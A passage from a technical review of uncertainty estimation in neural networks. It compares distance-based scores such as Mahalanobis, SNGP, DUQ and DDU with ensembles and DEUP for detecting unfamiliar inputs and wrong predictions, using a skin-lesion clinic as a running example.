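To measure the uncertainty from the data sample, they apply this correction to separate batches, or to the full dataset and one or more bootstrap resamples. This takes at least two corrected predictions, each of which requires two trained networks. The resulting confidence interval has the right coverage in large samples even with only two predictions, but it is then rarely narrow enough to be useful. It extends 12.7 estimated standard errors to either side, compared with about 2 when there are many predictions. The published interval widths suggest that the experiments used four batches, and therefore eight networks.

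In the simulation with 16 variables and 1,024 examples, the 95% intervals from batching contained the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions. The intervals from Monte Carlo dropout were about twice as wide but contained the true value in only 87.

These results come from regression on smooth functions with extremely wide networks, with 32,768 units in each hidden layer when there were 1,024 examples. The theory also excludes the change in features that makes distance hard to interpret in an ordinary network. Both papers evaluate predictions at a point in the centre of the data, where the Mahalanobis distance is at or near zero, so they offer little evidence about how either part of the variance changes as an input moves away from the training data.

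The wide-network formula shows that data uncertainty can fall as distance grows, even when the features are fixed. Suppose there is one training example $(x_1,y_1)$, the penalty is negligible, and the kernel falls from 1 at $x_1$ to 0 far away. Let $\rho$ be the kernel's value at $x$, and suppose the outputs of untrained networks have variance 1 and the same correlation $\rho$. The prediction is $s(x)+\rho\,(y_1-s(x_1))$. Its procedural part is $1-\rho^2$, and its data part is $\rho^2\sigma^2$ if only the noise in $y_1$ changes between datasets. Moving away from the example raises the procedural part from 0 to 1 and lowers the data part from $\sigma^2$ to 0, whereas in linear regression the data part rises with distance. The kernels of real networks need not fall to zero, so the result may not hold for a particular network.

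### Averaging distances over training runs

A clinic that already has an ensemble might try to include procedural uncertainty by computing a distance score for each member and taking the average or the variance. The average is less noisy than a single score and may detect unfamiliar inputs better. The variance measures how much the score depends on the training run, but neither the average nor the variance measures how much the prediction depends on the training run.

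The toy lesion classifier shows why. Suppose two training runs end with the same centroids, covariance and last layer but place a new lesion at different positions:

| Positions in the two runs | Mahalanobis scores | Predicted probabilities of malignancy |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) and (0, 3) | 4 and 36 | 0.018 and 0.018 |
| (0, 0) and (4, 0) | 0 and 0 | 0.018 and 0.982 |

In the first row, the scores differ greatly but the predictions agree, because the two positions differ only in a feature that the last layer ignores. In the second row, each run places the lesion exactly at a centroid, so both scores are zero, but the runs choose different classes. To measure procedural uncertainty, the clinic must compare the runs' predictions. It also can't average the feature vectors first, because separately trained networks don't share feature coordinates.

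The instability of the scores can still matter for detection. In the CIFAR-100 tests from *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network*, AUROC varied widely between runs for DUQ and even more for SNGP. With smoothed noise as the OOD input, SNGP's AUROC averaged 0.609 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.125. A published AUROC from a single SNGP or DUQ network could therefore be far from the result of another run. These figures don't measure how much the networks' class predictions varied.

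### The missing comparison

Jiménez and colleagues did not compare SNGP, DUQ or the Mahalanobis detector with their reference distribution. Of the methods they tested, the Gaussian process is the most similar to SNGP, and its variance on the taxi trips was about five times the reference. But it used raw inputs rather than learned features, so this result is weak evidence about SNGP. Wizgall and colleagues compared single-network scores with a known epistemic uncertainty, but did not divide that uncertainty into variation over datasets and over training runs.

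Comparing a distance score with the data part of the uncertainty would take little compute on the synthetic dataset, where the 200 reference networks are small. But a high correlation would not show that the score tracks the data part specifically. Jiménez and colleagues found that the data and procedural parts were strongly correlated across inputs, so a score that followed one would probably appear to follow the other. Changing the size of the training set would be more informative. Data uncertainty should shrink as the set grows, while a typical Mahalanobis distance may hardly change, as in the linear example, where ten times as much data left $D^2$ at 4 and cut the variance by a factor of ten.

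## Systematic bias: wrong predictions close to the training data

The formula that converts a Mahalanobis distance into data uncertainty assumes that the linear model is correct. When the model is wrong, its prediction for an input in the middle of the training data can be poor whatever the training set or training run, and a distance score does not measure this systematic bias.

### A straight line fitted to a curve

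Suppose the truth is $y=x^2$ with no noise, the inputs are uniform on $[-1,1]$, and the model is a straight line. The slope of the best line is the covariance of $x$ and $x^2$ divided by the variance of $x$, which is zero because the curve is symmetric. The best line is therefore the constant 1/3, the average of $x^2$. The inputs have mean 0 and variance 1/3, so the squared Mahalanobis distance is $D^2=3x^2$ and the absolute error is $|x^2-1/3|=|D^2-1|/3$.

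| $x$ | Squared distance | Prediction | Truth | Size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| 0.577 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 |
| 0.816 | 2 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.333 | 1 | 0.667 |

For the 58% of inputs between −0.577 and 0.577, the error falls as the distance rises. Farther out, the error rises with the distance. Checking the most distant tenth of the inputs would catch the largest errors but none of those near the centre.

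More training data doesn't reduce the error at $x=0$, which stays at 1/3. With $n$ training examples, the nearest one to $x=0$ is on average $1/(n+1)$ away, or about 0.01 for 100 examples and 0.0001 for 10,000. The standard deviation of the prediction at $x=0$ across training sets falls from about 0.03 with 100 examples to 0.003 with 10,000, so data uncertainty also vanishes. Procedural uncertainty is zero, as in the earlier linear regression.

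All of this error is approximation error, because no straight line does better on average. Giving the model $x^2$ as a second feature would remove it, but the distances between inputs do not show that this feature is missing.

### Why labels have so little influence

A distance is computed only from inputs, so it does not measure how far a prediction is from the outcome. If we replaced every target in the example with a random number, the fitted line and its errors would change, but every distance would stay the same.

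The same is true of the variance in Gaussian-process regression. Let $k$ be the vector of kernel values between a new input and the training inputs, $K$ the matrix of kernel values among the training inputs, $\sigma^2$ the noise variance and $y$ the training targets. The prediction $m(x)$ and its variance $v(x)$ are

$$m(x)=k^{\top}(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}y,\qquad v(x)=k(x,x)-k^{\top}(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}k$$

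With fixed kernel settings and a fixed $\sigma^2$, the targets affect the prediction but not its variance. Suppose 100 training examples share one position, with $k(x,x)=1$ and $\sigma^2=1$. The variance there is $1-100/101$, or about 0.01, whether all 100 targets are 5 or half are 0 and half are 10. In the second case, every target lies about five noise standard deviations from the prediction, which is strong evidence against the model's assumptions but does not affect the variance.

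Given enough data, a Gaussian process with a flexible kernel, such as a smooth, bump-shaped one, can fit $x^2$ closely, and its bias disappears along with its variance. Bias is a greater danger when the kernel suits the function poorly. *DEUP* (Lahlou, Jain and colleagues, 2021) shows a Gaussian process fitted to points at both ends of an interval. In the gap between them, the true function lies well outside the band of one standard deviation. With five more points, the estimated standard deviation is almost zero everywhere, despite the large errors of the first fit.

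Labels do affect most deep distance methods indirectly. They shape the feature map during training and determine which examples define each class centroid. Users also usually tune kernel settings to fit the targets. In the example with targets of 0 and 10, tuning would raise the noise variance from 1 to about 25 and the variance at that position from 0.01 to 0.2. But the same noise variance applies to all inputs, so raising it also raises the uncertainty where the model is right. In SNGP's classification covariance, the factor $p(1-p)$ depends on the labels through the trained network's predictions.

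None of these influences depends on whether the predictions are right. Suppose a clerk swaps "benign" and "malignant" throughout the clinic's training set. The two centroids swap labels, and $p(1-p)$ stays the same because $p$ becomes $1-p$. A network trained on these labels would get almost every lesion wrong. Apart from random differences between training runs, its Mahalanobis scores and the disagreement within an ensemble would be the same as before.

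### Heavy regularisation

A model can be systematically wrong even if its class contains the truth. Take the model $\hat y=\tfrac13+c\,(x^2-\tfrac13)$, which is exactly right at $c=1$, and add a penalty $\lambda c^2$ to the mean squared error. With plenty of data, the best value is

$$c=\frac{v}{v+\lambda},\qquad v=\mathrm{Var}(x^2)=\frac{4}{45}\approx0.089$$

If $\lambda=v$, then $c=0.5$ and the prediction at $x=0$ is 1/6 instead of 0. This estimation bias remains however large the dataset grows, if $\lambda$ stays fixed. If the targets were noisy, the same penalty would cut the variance of $c$ due to noise to a quarter of its unpenalised value. The penalty makes the model more stable but less accurate, so anyone who measured epistemic uncertainty by variance alone would think the model had improved.

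Jiménez and colleagues make this argument about neural networks, where weight decay, dropout and early stopping act as regularisation. Several distance methods add more regularisation to make their distances meaningful. DUQ's gradient penalty, for example, slightly lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10. Some of that loss may be due to bias, but we cannot tell how much from accuracy alone.

### Consistently wrong labels

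Random and consistent labelling errors have different effects. If a laboratory mislabels a random 10% of clearly benign lesions, a well-fitted network predicts a 0.1 probability of malignancy for such lesions. The entropy of that prediction is 0.33, so a user can see that it is uncertain.

Now suppose the laboratory always records one malignant type as benign. The network learns to predict a probability of malignancy near zero for these lesions. A new lesion of this type lies close to many training examples with the same label, so the distance and the entropy are both low. Collecting more photographs from the same laboratory would bring the nearest neighbours even closer and lower the entropy further. No score that uses only the training data can reveal the mistake, whether or not it is based on distance. Finding the mistake requires an independent second reading of some of the biopsies.

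### Misleading cues

A network can also learn a cue that correlates with the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease. Suppose both classes are equally common, and doctors place a ruler beside 90% of malignant lesions and 10% of benign ones. A network that relies on the ruler alone predicts a 0.9 probability of malignancy for every photograph with a ruler. To this network, a benign lesion with a ruler has the features of a typical malignant one, so it lies near the malignant centroid and gets a confident wrong prediction.

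In *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ming, Yin and Li (2021) trained a ResNet on the Waterbirds dataset, in which waterbirds appear mostly against water and landbirds mostly against land. Their OOD inputs were photographs of water and land that resembled the training backgrounds but belonged to neither class. The network classified 93.9% of the water scenes as waterbirds and 80.7% of the land scenes as landbirds.

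They repeated the test with CelebA, a set of photographs of faces. The network had to tell grey hair from other hair, and 82.9% of the grey-haired people in its training data were men. The OOD inputs were bald men. A third test used coloured digits. For comparison, they also used OOD images without the cue, such as house numbers. The table gives the share of OOD images that each score accepted when its threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images.

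| Training data | With the cue: softmax confidence | With the cue: Mahalanobis | Without the cue: softmax confidence | Without the cue: Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.7% | 69.4% | 47.5% | 0.8% |
| CelebA | 83.7% | 78.8% | 22.6% | 2.3% |
| Coloured digits | 43.0% | 15.0% | 3.2% | below 0.1% |

The Mahalanobis detector rejected nearly all the images without the cue but accepted most of the empty landscapes and bald men. Its AUROC on Waterbirds fell from 0.995 without the cue to 0.827 with it.

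The shared cue is probably not the only reason for this gap, since a bald man resembles the CelebA photographs in many other ways that a house number does not. Ming and colleagues varied the strength of the correlation on Waterbirds and measured its effect with a different score, calculated from the logits. When the background carried no information about the bird, the score accepted 59.9% of the landscapes. That share rose to 74.4% when 90% of the birds appeared against the matching background, with a standard deviation of about 12 points between runs. So the landscapes were hard to reject even without the correlation, and the correlation probably made them harder to reject.

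Their theoretical model shows how such an input can get a confident prediction and still lie close to the training data. Suppose each class has two features, a true feature $z_1$ that identifies the class and a feature $z_2$ that reflects the cue. Both have a mean of 1 for the first class and −1 for the second, and a standard deviation of 1. If the classes are equally common, the best classifier gives the first class a probability of $1/(1+e^{-2(z_1+z_2)})$. An input with no true signal ($z_1=0$) and a strong cue ($z_2=2.3$) gets a probability of 0.99. Its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest centroid is $1^2+1.3^2\approx2.7$, well below the 95% threshold of about 6 for two features. If the true feature separated the classes more widely, its absence would add more to the distance, and the detector could reject the input.

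These experiments used unfamiliar images, so they are indirect evidence about familiar ones. A landbird photographed against water would be the direct equivalent of a benign lesion with a ruler, but Ming and colleagues did not report Mahalanobis scores for such images.

### When bias looks like noise

Bias near the training data can appear in another part of a model's output. Many regression networks predict a noise variance $s(x)$ along with the mean $\hat f(x)$, and train both with the loss

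$$\frac{(y-\hat f(x))^2}{2s(x)}+\frac{\log s(x)}{2}$$

For a given prediction, the expected loss is smallest when $s(x)$ equals the expected squared residual. If $y=f(x)+\epsilon$, where $f$ is the truth and the noise $\epsilon$ has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2(x)$, then

$$\mathbb E\big[(y-\hat f)^2\big]=(f-\hat f)^2+2(f-\hat f)\,\mathbb E[\epsilon]+\mathbb E[\epsilon^2]=(f-\hat f)^2+\sigma^2$$

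The middle term vanishes because the noise averages to zero. When every training run gives nearly the same $\hat f$, the remaining error is bias, so the estimated noise variance is the true noise variance plus the squared bias. With a noise variance of 1 and a bias of 2, the estimate would be 5. The main text of the paper by Jiménez and colleagues adds another $\sigma^2$ to the expected squared residual, which would give 6. If $y$ is the observed target, this counts the noise twice. Their appendix has the correct version.

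In the flat-line example, a flexible noise estimate would be 1/9 at $x=0$, although the data contain no noise. The total uncertainty is about right, but a user who mistook it for noise would conclude that a better model could not reduce it.

Jiménez and colleagues found this pattern in deep ensembles trained on their synthetic dataset. In the nearly noiseless region where the curve oscillates, the ensemble failed to fit the true function and estimated far too much noise. Its members also made similar predictions, so its epistemic uncertainty stayed low. With more data, the noise estimate improved elsewhere but not in this region, where the ensemble only became more confident. The researchers attribute this to regularisation, which is plausible, but they did not vary its strength. The small number of training points in that region could have had a similar effect.

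Averaged over the test inputs, the ensemble's bias fell from 0.147 with 100 training examples to 0.100 with 500, while its epistemic variance fell from 0.007 to 0.004. The paper compares these figures directly, although variance is in squared units. The average squared bias must be at least the square of the average bias, or 0.022 and 0.010, so it was at least 2.5 times the variance in both cases. The Gaussian process in the same experiment improved less, with its bias falling from 0.194 to 0.172 and its variance unchanged.

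The evidence from the New York taxi trips is weaker. The ensemble's average noise variance was 0.1222, almost the same as the reference value of 0.1218, and the gap was larger only for trips the model predicted less accurately. The reference came from networks trained on all 1.2 million trips. Any bias that more data did not remove would have inflated the reference too, so the comparison cannot detect that bias.

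Methods such as DDU, which pair a feature density with softmax entropy, could fail in a similar way. Suppose one in five lesions with a typical benign colour and border is of a malignant type that only texture reveals, and the network ignores texture. It predicts a 0.2 probability of malignancy for all of them, with an entropy of 0.50. Given the whole photograph, the true probability is 0 or 1, so there is no aleatoric uncertainty. DDU would nonetheless classify each lesion as familiar but ambiguous. The clinic would rightly order a biopsy but wrongly conclude that a better network could not help. This is an inference from the result of Jiménez and colleagues, who tested only regression and did not include DDU.

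Consistently wrong labels and reliable but misleading cues instead produce low entropy, because the training labels agree with the network's predictions. DDU would therefore treat the lesion as familiar and unambiguous.

### Checking predictions on held-out data

Distance scores were not meant to find errors of this kind. Lee and colleagues built the Mahalanobis detector to find unfamiliar and adversarial inputs, so missing a biased prediction on an ordinary lesion is not a failure at that task. This defense is weaker when a paper or a user calls the score "epistemic uncertainty", because that label also covers systematic bias.

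Another reply is that users can check for bias separately. Jiménez and colleagues recommend using held-out data or expert knowledge to do this. Users have to check groups of inputs, because errors can cancel in an overall average. The flat line's residuals average zero over the whole interval but −0.32 for inputs between −0.2 and 0.2.

Whether a check finds the bias also depends on how it groups the cases. In the texture example, 20% of the lesions with a prediction of 0.2 are malignant, so a check that groups lesions by predicted probability would find nothing wrong. It would have to group them by texture to show that the network's predictions are too low for one type and too high for the rest.

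| Source of bias | Distance | Entropy or estimated noise | Error on held-out data from the same clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model too simple or too heavily regularised | Low | High | High |
| Consistently wrong labels | Low | Low | Low |
| Cue that usually matches the label | Low | Low | Low overall, high where the cue is misleading |

Held-out photographs from the same clinic have the same labelling mistakes and most of the same misleading cues. By relying on the ruler, the network would classify 90% of them correctly. Photographs from a hospital that puts a ruler beside every lesion would expose the problem, because the network would classify every benign lesion as malignant.

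### Predicting the error directly

Lahlou and colleagues' Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction (DEUP) turns the held-out check into a score for each input. It estimates the excess risk, the model's expected loss minus that of the best possible predictor. For squared error, the best predictor's loss is the noise variance, so the excess risk is $(f-\hat f)^2$. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, the excess risk is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true label probabilities to the predicted ones. For a lesion with a true malignancy probability of 0.6 and a prediction of 0.2, the expected loss is 1.055, the best possible loss is 0.673 and the excess risk is 0.382.

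Excess risk includes the bias that variance leaves out. Futami, Iwata and colleagues (2022) relate the two for regression in *Excess risk analysis for epistemic uncertainty with application to variational inference*. If a model's members are different draws of its weights, their average excess risk equals the squared error of their mean prediction plus their variance, so the variance is a lower bound on their average excess risk. Suppose two networks predict a lesion thickness of 1 and 3 millimetres, and the true expected thickness is 6. Their squared errors are 25 and 9, which average 17. The variance accounts for only 1 of this, and the other 16 is the squared error of their mean prediction, 2.

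Futami and colleagues point out that nobody can calculate the true excess risk from the input alone, because it depends on the unknown label distribution. DEUP estimates it from observed outcomes:

1. Train the main model.
2. Compute its loss on labelled examples that it did not train on.
3. Train a second model to predict this loss.
4. For a new input, subtract an estimate of the noise from the predicted loss.

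In the flat-line example, the second model would learn the curve $(x^2-\tfrac13)^2$. The data have no noise, so the score would be 0.11 at $x=0$ and zero at $x=0.577$, matching the actual squared errors.

When the data do contain noise, Step 4 needs an estimate of it. Lahlou and colleagues suggest using repeated measurements of the same input or the known error of an instrument. If neither is available, they subtract nothing and treat the predicted loss as an upper estimate of the excess risk. This is reasonable for ranking inputs if the noise is similar for all of them. The main model's noise output is unsuitable because it includes the squared bias. At $x=0$ it would be 1/9, and subtracting it would reduce the score to zero.

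The second model can take the input, an estimate of the training density at that input, the variance from another uncertainty method, and a flag for whether the example was in the training set. A distance-based score can thus help predict the error without having to equal it. Retraining the main model on more data changes its error at a given input, and the density and variance help the second model adjust to that change.

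Lahlou and colleagues had no spare held-out set for image classification, so they trained temporary networks on eight CIFAR-10 classes at a time and used the other two as unfamiliar examples. They then trained the main network on all ten classes. They tested DEUP on images of house numbers and measured the rank correlation between each score and the main network's loss. They took the variance from DUE, the Gaussian-process method with inducing points.

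| Score | Rank correlation with loss |
|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.287 |
| DUQ | 0.376 |
| DUE | 0.378 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.381 |
| DEUP, image only | 0.352 |
| DEUP, image, density and variance | 0.382 |
| DEUP, density and variance | 0.419 |
| DEUP, density, variance and training flag | 0.426 |

DEUP had the highest correlation, but its AUROC for detecting the house numbers was 0.933, the same as the ensemble's. The test also provides little evidence about bias near the training data. For a house number, the correct output is zero for every class, so the loss depends only on the confidence the network assigns to each class.

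A test on cancer drugs comes closer to the problem. The models predicted how well pairs of drugs work together, using 1,385 examples from one type of cancer cell. The correlation between predicted uncertainty and the size of the error was 0.47 for DEUP, 0.30 for an ensemble of three and 0.12 for DUE. DEUP's 68% intervals contained only 36% of the test values, but the other methods' intervals contained at most 15%. The researchers did not subtract the noise here either, so the result shows that DEUP can predict total error, not that it can isolate bias.

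DEUP also loses part of the computational advantage of distance methods. With density and variance as inputs, it takes about as much computation to train as an ensemble of five models, and it needs labelled examples that the main model was not trained on. If those examples contain the laboratory's consistent labelling mistake, the second model will learn to predict a low loss there.

The method is also weak far from the labelled data, where the second model has no errors to learn from. In the flat-line example, a second model that levelled off outside the training range would predict a squared error of 0.44 at $x=3$, while the true value is 75. The squared Mahalanobis distance there is 27, nine times the largest value in the training range, so a distance score would easily flag the input. The results on house numbers also hint at this weakness. The second model did worst when its only input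 was the image, and it had to train on held-out classes as stand-ins for unfamiliar images. Those classes were still animals and vehicles, and a network's errors on them may be a poor guide to its errors on images of carpet.

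## Testing whether the score finds unfamiliar inputs or wrong predictions

A distance score can detect unfamiliar inputs perfectly and still be useless for finding wrong predictions. Suppose three familiar inputs have distances of 1, 2 and 3, three inputs from a shifted distribution have distances of 4, 5 and 6, and the model misclassifies the inputs at 2 and 5. Every shifted input has a larger distance than every familiar one, so the AUROC for detecting the shift is 1. To measure error detection, we compare each of the two wrong predictions with each of the four correct ones. The wrong prediction at 5 has a larger distance than the correct ones at 1, 3 and 4, and the wrong prediction at 2 has a larger distance than the correct one at 1. The wrong prediction has the larger distance in four of the eight pairs, so the AUROC for detecting errors is 0.5, no better than guessing.

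A skin clinic needs to detect unfamiliar inputs if it wants to reject photographs of carpets, and wrong predictions if it wants a dermatologist to recheck doubtful diagnoses. Gillis and Trappenberg treat out-of-distribution (OOD) detection as a separate task from selective prediction, in which a model declines to answer when it is uncertain. Most published tests of distance scores cover only OOD detection.

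### Ranking errors on corrupted images

In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2022), Postels, Segu and colleagues tested whether deterministic uncertainty methods could also find errors. They trained networks on clean CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 images and tested them on copies with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, each at five levels of severity. For each kind, they pooled the clean images with all five severities and computed the AUROC for separating wrong predictions from correct ones. All the methods used the same type of network, and the results are averages over five training runs.

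They also introduced a measure based on how accuracy changes as a user accepts more predictions, starting with the least uncertain. Let $F(q)$ be the accuracy on the fraction $q$ of inputs with the lowest uncertainty, and let $F_R$ be the accuracy expected from a random order, which is simply the overall accuracy. With $N$ inputs, the area under the lift curve is

$$\mathrm{AULC}=-1+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{F(i/N)}{F_R}$$

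Dividing this by the AULC of a perfect ordering gives the relative measure, rAULC. It is 1 for a perfect ordering, 0 on average for a random one, and negative if errors tend to have low uncertainty.

In the six-input example, accepting predictions in order of distance, nearest first, gives accuracies of 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.75, 0.6 and 0.67. The AULC is 0.046 and a perfect ordering would give 0.367, so the rAULC is 0.125. The rAULC is above zero even though the AUROC is 0.5, because the nearest input has a correct prediction and counts towards all six accuracies. The rAULC gives extra weight to the predictions a user would accept first.

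Postels and colleagues describe both measures as tests of "calibration". Calibration usually means that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, but these measures depend only on the order of the uncertainties.

The table adds their results for OOD detection with the same CIFAR-10 networks. MIR and DCU, like DDU, fit Gaussians to the features. MIR trains the network so that a decoder can reconstruct the input from its features, and DCU first trains the network to tell individual images apart.

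| Score | Errors, corrupted CIFAR-10 (AUROC) | Errors (rAULC) | House numbers as OOD (AUROC) | CIFAR-100 as OOD (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDU density | 0.673 | 0.441 | 0.663 | 0.638 |
| DUQ | 0.773 | 0.614 | 0.843 | 0.766 |
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.708 | not given | not given |
| MIR | 0.790 | 0.697 | 0.916 | 0.840 |
| DCU | 0.794 | 0.706 | 0.992 | 0.921 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.766 | 0.925 | 0.861 |
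| Ensemble of ten | 0.850 | 0.833 | 0.937 | 0.758 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.866 | 0.829 | 0.885 | 0.820 |

DCU's results are the clearest evidence that a method can be good at detecting unfamiliar inputs without being equally good at finding wrong predictions. DCU was the best method at detecting both OOD datasets, but its AUROC for ranking errors was only 0.012 higher than softmax entropy's, and its rAULC was slightly worse. Monte Carlo dropout ranked errors best but was worse than DCU at detecting both OOD datasets. It took 5.2 milliseconds per image, compared with 0.4 for an ordinary network and for SNGP.

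DDU's result is harder to interpret. Its density also performed poorly at OOD detection, with an AUROC of 0.663 on the house numbers, while Mukhoti and colleagues had reported 0.979 for the same pair of datasets with a different network. The low AUROC for finding errors could therefore partly reflect a poor fit of the Gaussians. Postels and colleagues also tested the density alone, whereas the full DDU procedure uses softmax entropy to judge familiar inputs. Their result is a reason for caution about using the density to find errors, but it does not measure how well the full procedure works.

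DUQ was also at a disadvantage. Postels and colleagues chose each method's regularisation strength by its validation loss, which gave DUQ a gradient penalty of zero on CIFAR-10. They therefore tested DUQ without the component that had improved its detection of house numbers in the original experiments.

On the other hand, pooling the severities makes the error test easier for a distance score. Suppose the model in the six-input example makes its errors at 4 and 5 instead of 2 and 5. The AUROC over all six inputs is then 0.75, because both errors are farther out than all the familiar inputs. Among the shifted inputs alone it is 0, because the only correct prediction is the farthest one. Severe corruptions cause more errors, so a score that only measures severity can do well when the severities are pooled, but DDU's density did badly even with pooling.

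### Simulated driving

Postels and colleagues repeated the comparison on semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class such as road, car or sky to every pixel. They used a driving simulator and corrupted photographs of city streets. In the simulator, they trained the networks on midday scenes and tested them on scenes that became darker as the sun set or wetter as the rain increased.

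| Score | Errors, street photographs (AUROC) | Errors, simulator (AUROC) | Errors, simulator (rAULC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDU density | 0.731 | 0.467 | −0.038 |
| MIR | 0.729 | 0.744 | 0.619 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.846 | 0.843 | 0.730 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.853 | 0.813 |
| Softmax entropy | 0.815 | 0.854 | 0.818 |
| Ensemble | 0.835 | 0.863 | 0.812 |

In the simulator, DDU's density did slightly worse than guessing, and the paper does not explain why. Dark scenes may have caused the problem that Müller and Hein found with plain black images. If so, the density would have treated the darkest and hardest scenes as familiar.

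Postels and colleagues write that SNGP consistently outperforms softmax entropy. It does on corrupted CIFAR-10, corrupted CIFAR-100 and the street photographs, but in the simulator softmax entropy was ahead by 0.001 in AUROC and 0.005 in rAULC, which is probably a tie.

These averages can also hide dangerous errors. In an example with the sun just below the horizon, every network shown labelled the whole sky as a building, and the softmax network was the most confident. SNGP, MIR and Monte Carlo dropout assigned higher uncertainty to such errors. A user who mainly worries about severe shifts should therefore look at the results on those shifts separately, even if softmax entropy does well on average.

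### Stronger regularisation

If preserving distances improves an uncertainty score, stronger regularisation should also improve it, at least up to a point. Postels and colleagues tested this by rotating handwritten digits by up to 180 degrees and correlating the rAULC with the regularisation coefficient.

| Method | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation | Effect of a larger coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
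| DUQ | −0.83 | −0.83 | Stronger gradient penalty |
| DDU | −0.30 | −0.43 | Looser spectral normalisation |
| SNGP | 0.58 | 0.61 | Looser spectral normalisation |
| MIR | 0.76 | 0.96 | Stronger pressure to reconstruct the input |

A stronger gradient penalty went with worse error ranking in DUQ, and stronger reconstruction went with better ranking in MIR. The paper does not state whether the signs for DDU and SNGP refer to the coefficient or to the strength of the constraint. If they refer to the coefficient, better ranking went with looser constraints in SNGP and tighter ones in DDU. If they refer to the strength, the reverse is true.

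Postels and colleagues conclude that regularisation strength does not correlate strongly with performance in distance-aware methods. This describes DUQ poorly, since its correlation of −0.83 is strong but in the wrong direction. They suggest that pixel distance is a poor measure of similarity between images.

The experiment gives only weak evidence about spectral normalisation. The lower bound on distances does not hold without skip connections, and the paper mentions none in its network of three plain hidden layers. Rotation also makes some digits look like others. If a network classifies an upside-down 6 as a 9, for example, distance from the training images could not reveal the error.

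### Why features rank errors poorly

Postels and colleagues accept that an input's position in feature space contains information about whether the prediction is right. But they argue that the features also contain much that is unrelated to correctness, and that a density or distance mixes the two.

Lesions A and C from the toy classifier show how this happens. They have the same Mahalanobis score, but if the softmax probabilities are right, the network misclassifies about 2% of lesions like A and 50% of lesions like C, which lies halfway between the classes. Softmax entropy ranks C as more uncertain than A.

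*CORE* (2026), a paper on OOD detection, makes a similar distinction. It splits the feature vector into a part that determines the classifier's confidence and a perpendicular part that indicates whether the input belongs to the training distribution. These roughly correspond to $z_1$ and $z_2$ in the toy classifier. Standard distance scores add the two parts together, so they don't measure either one on its own.

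The same difference can favour distance scores when the task is to find shifts. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) points out that a familiar input near a class boundary can have low softmax confidence, so a softmax detector may wrongly flag it as out-of-distribution. The same low confidence is a useful warning when the task is to find wrong predictions.

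In their appendix, Postels and colleagues add that these scores leave out the variation between training runs. That omission may explain part of the ensemble's advantage, but the experiments do not isolate its effect.

### Medical images

Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, ran almost exactly the test the lesion clinic would need. They took 1,403 photographs of skin lesions without a ruler, trained networks on 90% of them, and kept the rest as familiar test images. They used 250 photographs with a ruler as OOD inputs. In a similar experiment on breast ultrasound, the OOD images contained annotations. They measured how well 16 scores separated OOD images from familiar ones, and how well the same scores separated wrong diagnoses from correct ones. The table shows AUROCs for the smaller of their two network types, a ResNet-18, averaged over five training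 runs.

| Score | Skin: rulers | Skin: errors | Breast: annotations | Breast: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.493 | 0.640 | 0.558 | 0.663 |
| Ensemble confidence | 0.499 | 0.642 | 0.560 | 0.664 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.769 | 0.621 | 0.771 | 0.527 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.702 | 0.571 | 0.627 | 0.505 |

The Mahalanobis score was far better than softmax confidence at detecting rulers and annotations but worse at detecting errors. The same was true with the other network, a VGG-16. On skin lesions with the ResNet-18, the Mahalanobis score trailed softmax confidence by only 0.019 at detecting errors, but on breast ultrasound it was little better than guessing. None of the scores detected errors well, and an ensemble barely improved on a single network.

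Anthony and Kamnitsas computed the distances at an early layer, where rulers are easiest to detect. Early layers contain less information about the diagnosis, so this choice could have worsened the error ranking. They report that the distances predicted accuracy poorly at every layer they tried, but they do not give the figures.

They also edited all 478 OOD images to remove the ruler or annotation and compared each network's diagnosis before and after. Some artefacts raised the network's confidence, which explains why softmax confidence failed to detect them. In some cases, the diagnosis was correct only when the artefact was present. Such a prediction counts as correct in an error-detection test, although the network could easily be wrong at a hospital that uses rulers differently. A good AUROC for errors can therefore overstate how reliable a classifier is on shifted data.

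When Anthony and Kamnitsas used softmax confidence to discard doubtful predictions, the remaining ones were more accurate, but the proportion of OOD images hardly changed. With the Mahalanobis score they removed more OOD images, but the remaining predictions could be less accurate than the original set. They got the best results by first discarding images with a high Mahalanobis distance and then those with low softmax confidence. This discarded more images in total, so a clinic would have to decide whether the gain justified the extra work.

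In a broader benchmark, *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt and Glocker (2022) compared nine confidence scores on six medical datasets and found that no advanced method consistently beat the softmax baseline at detecting errors. They concluded that better OOD detection does not necessarily lead to better error detection on familiar images.

### Larger datasets and language models

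Results from small images may not carry over to larger ones. In the ImageNet benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues, most methods came within 0.014 of an ordinary softmax network's AUROC for predicting errors on familiar photographs. SNGP's lead of about 0.05 on corrupted CIFAR-10 might therefore be smaller on ImageNet. As corruption increased, the methods' ability to rank errors declined on CIFAR-10 but stayed nearly constant on ImageNet, even when accuracy fell below 25%. The Mahalanobis detector was an exception to both ImageNet findings. On nine of the benchmark's 13 tasks, the rankings of methods on the two datasets had a correlation of 0.5 or less.

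*Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) reports that common detectors, including the Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours, get worse when all the training images come from one domain, such as medical imaging or industrial inspection. Standard benchmarks do not reveal this weakness because they use datasets such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which contain many kinds of object. In *CORE*'s tests, the performance of feature-based scores also varied the most between convolutional networks and transformers. A clinic therefore cannot safely assume that a detector's published AUROC applies to its own images and network.

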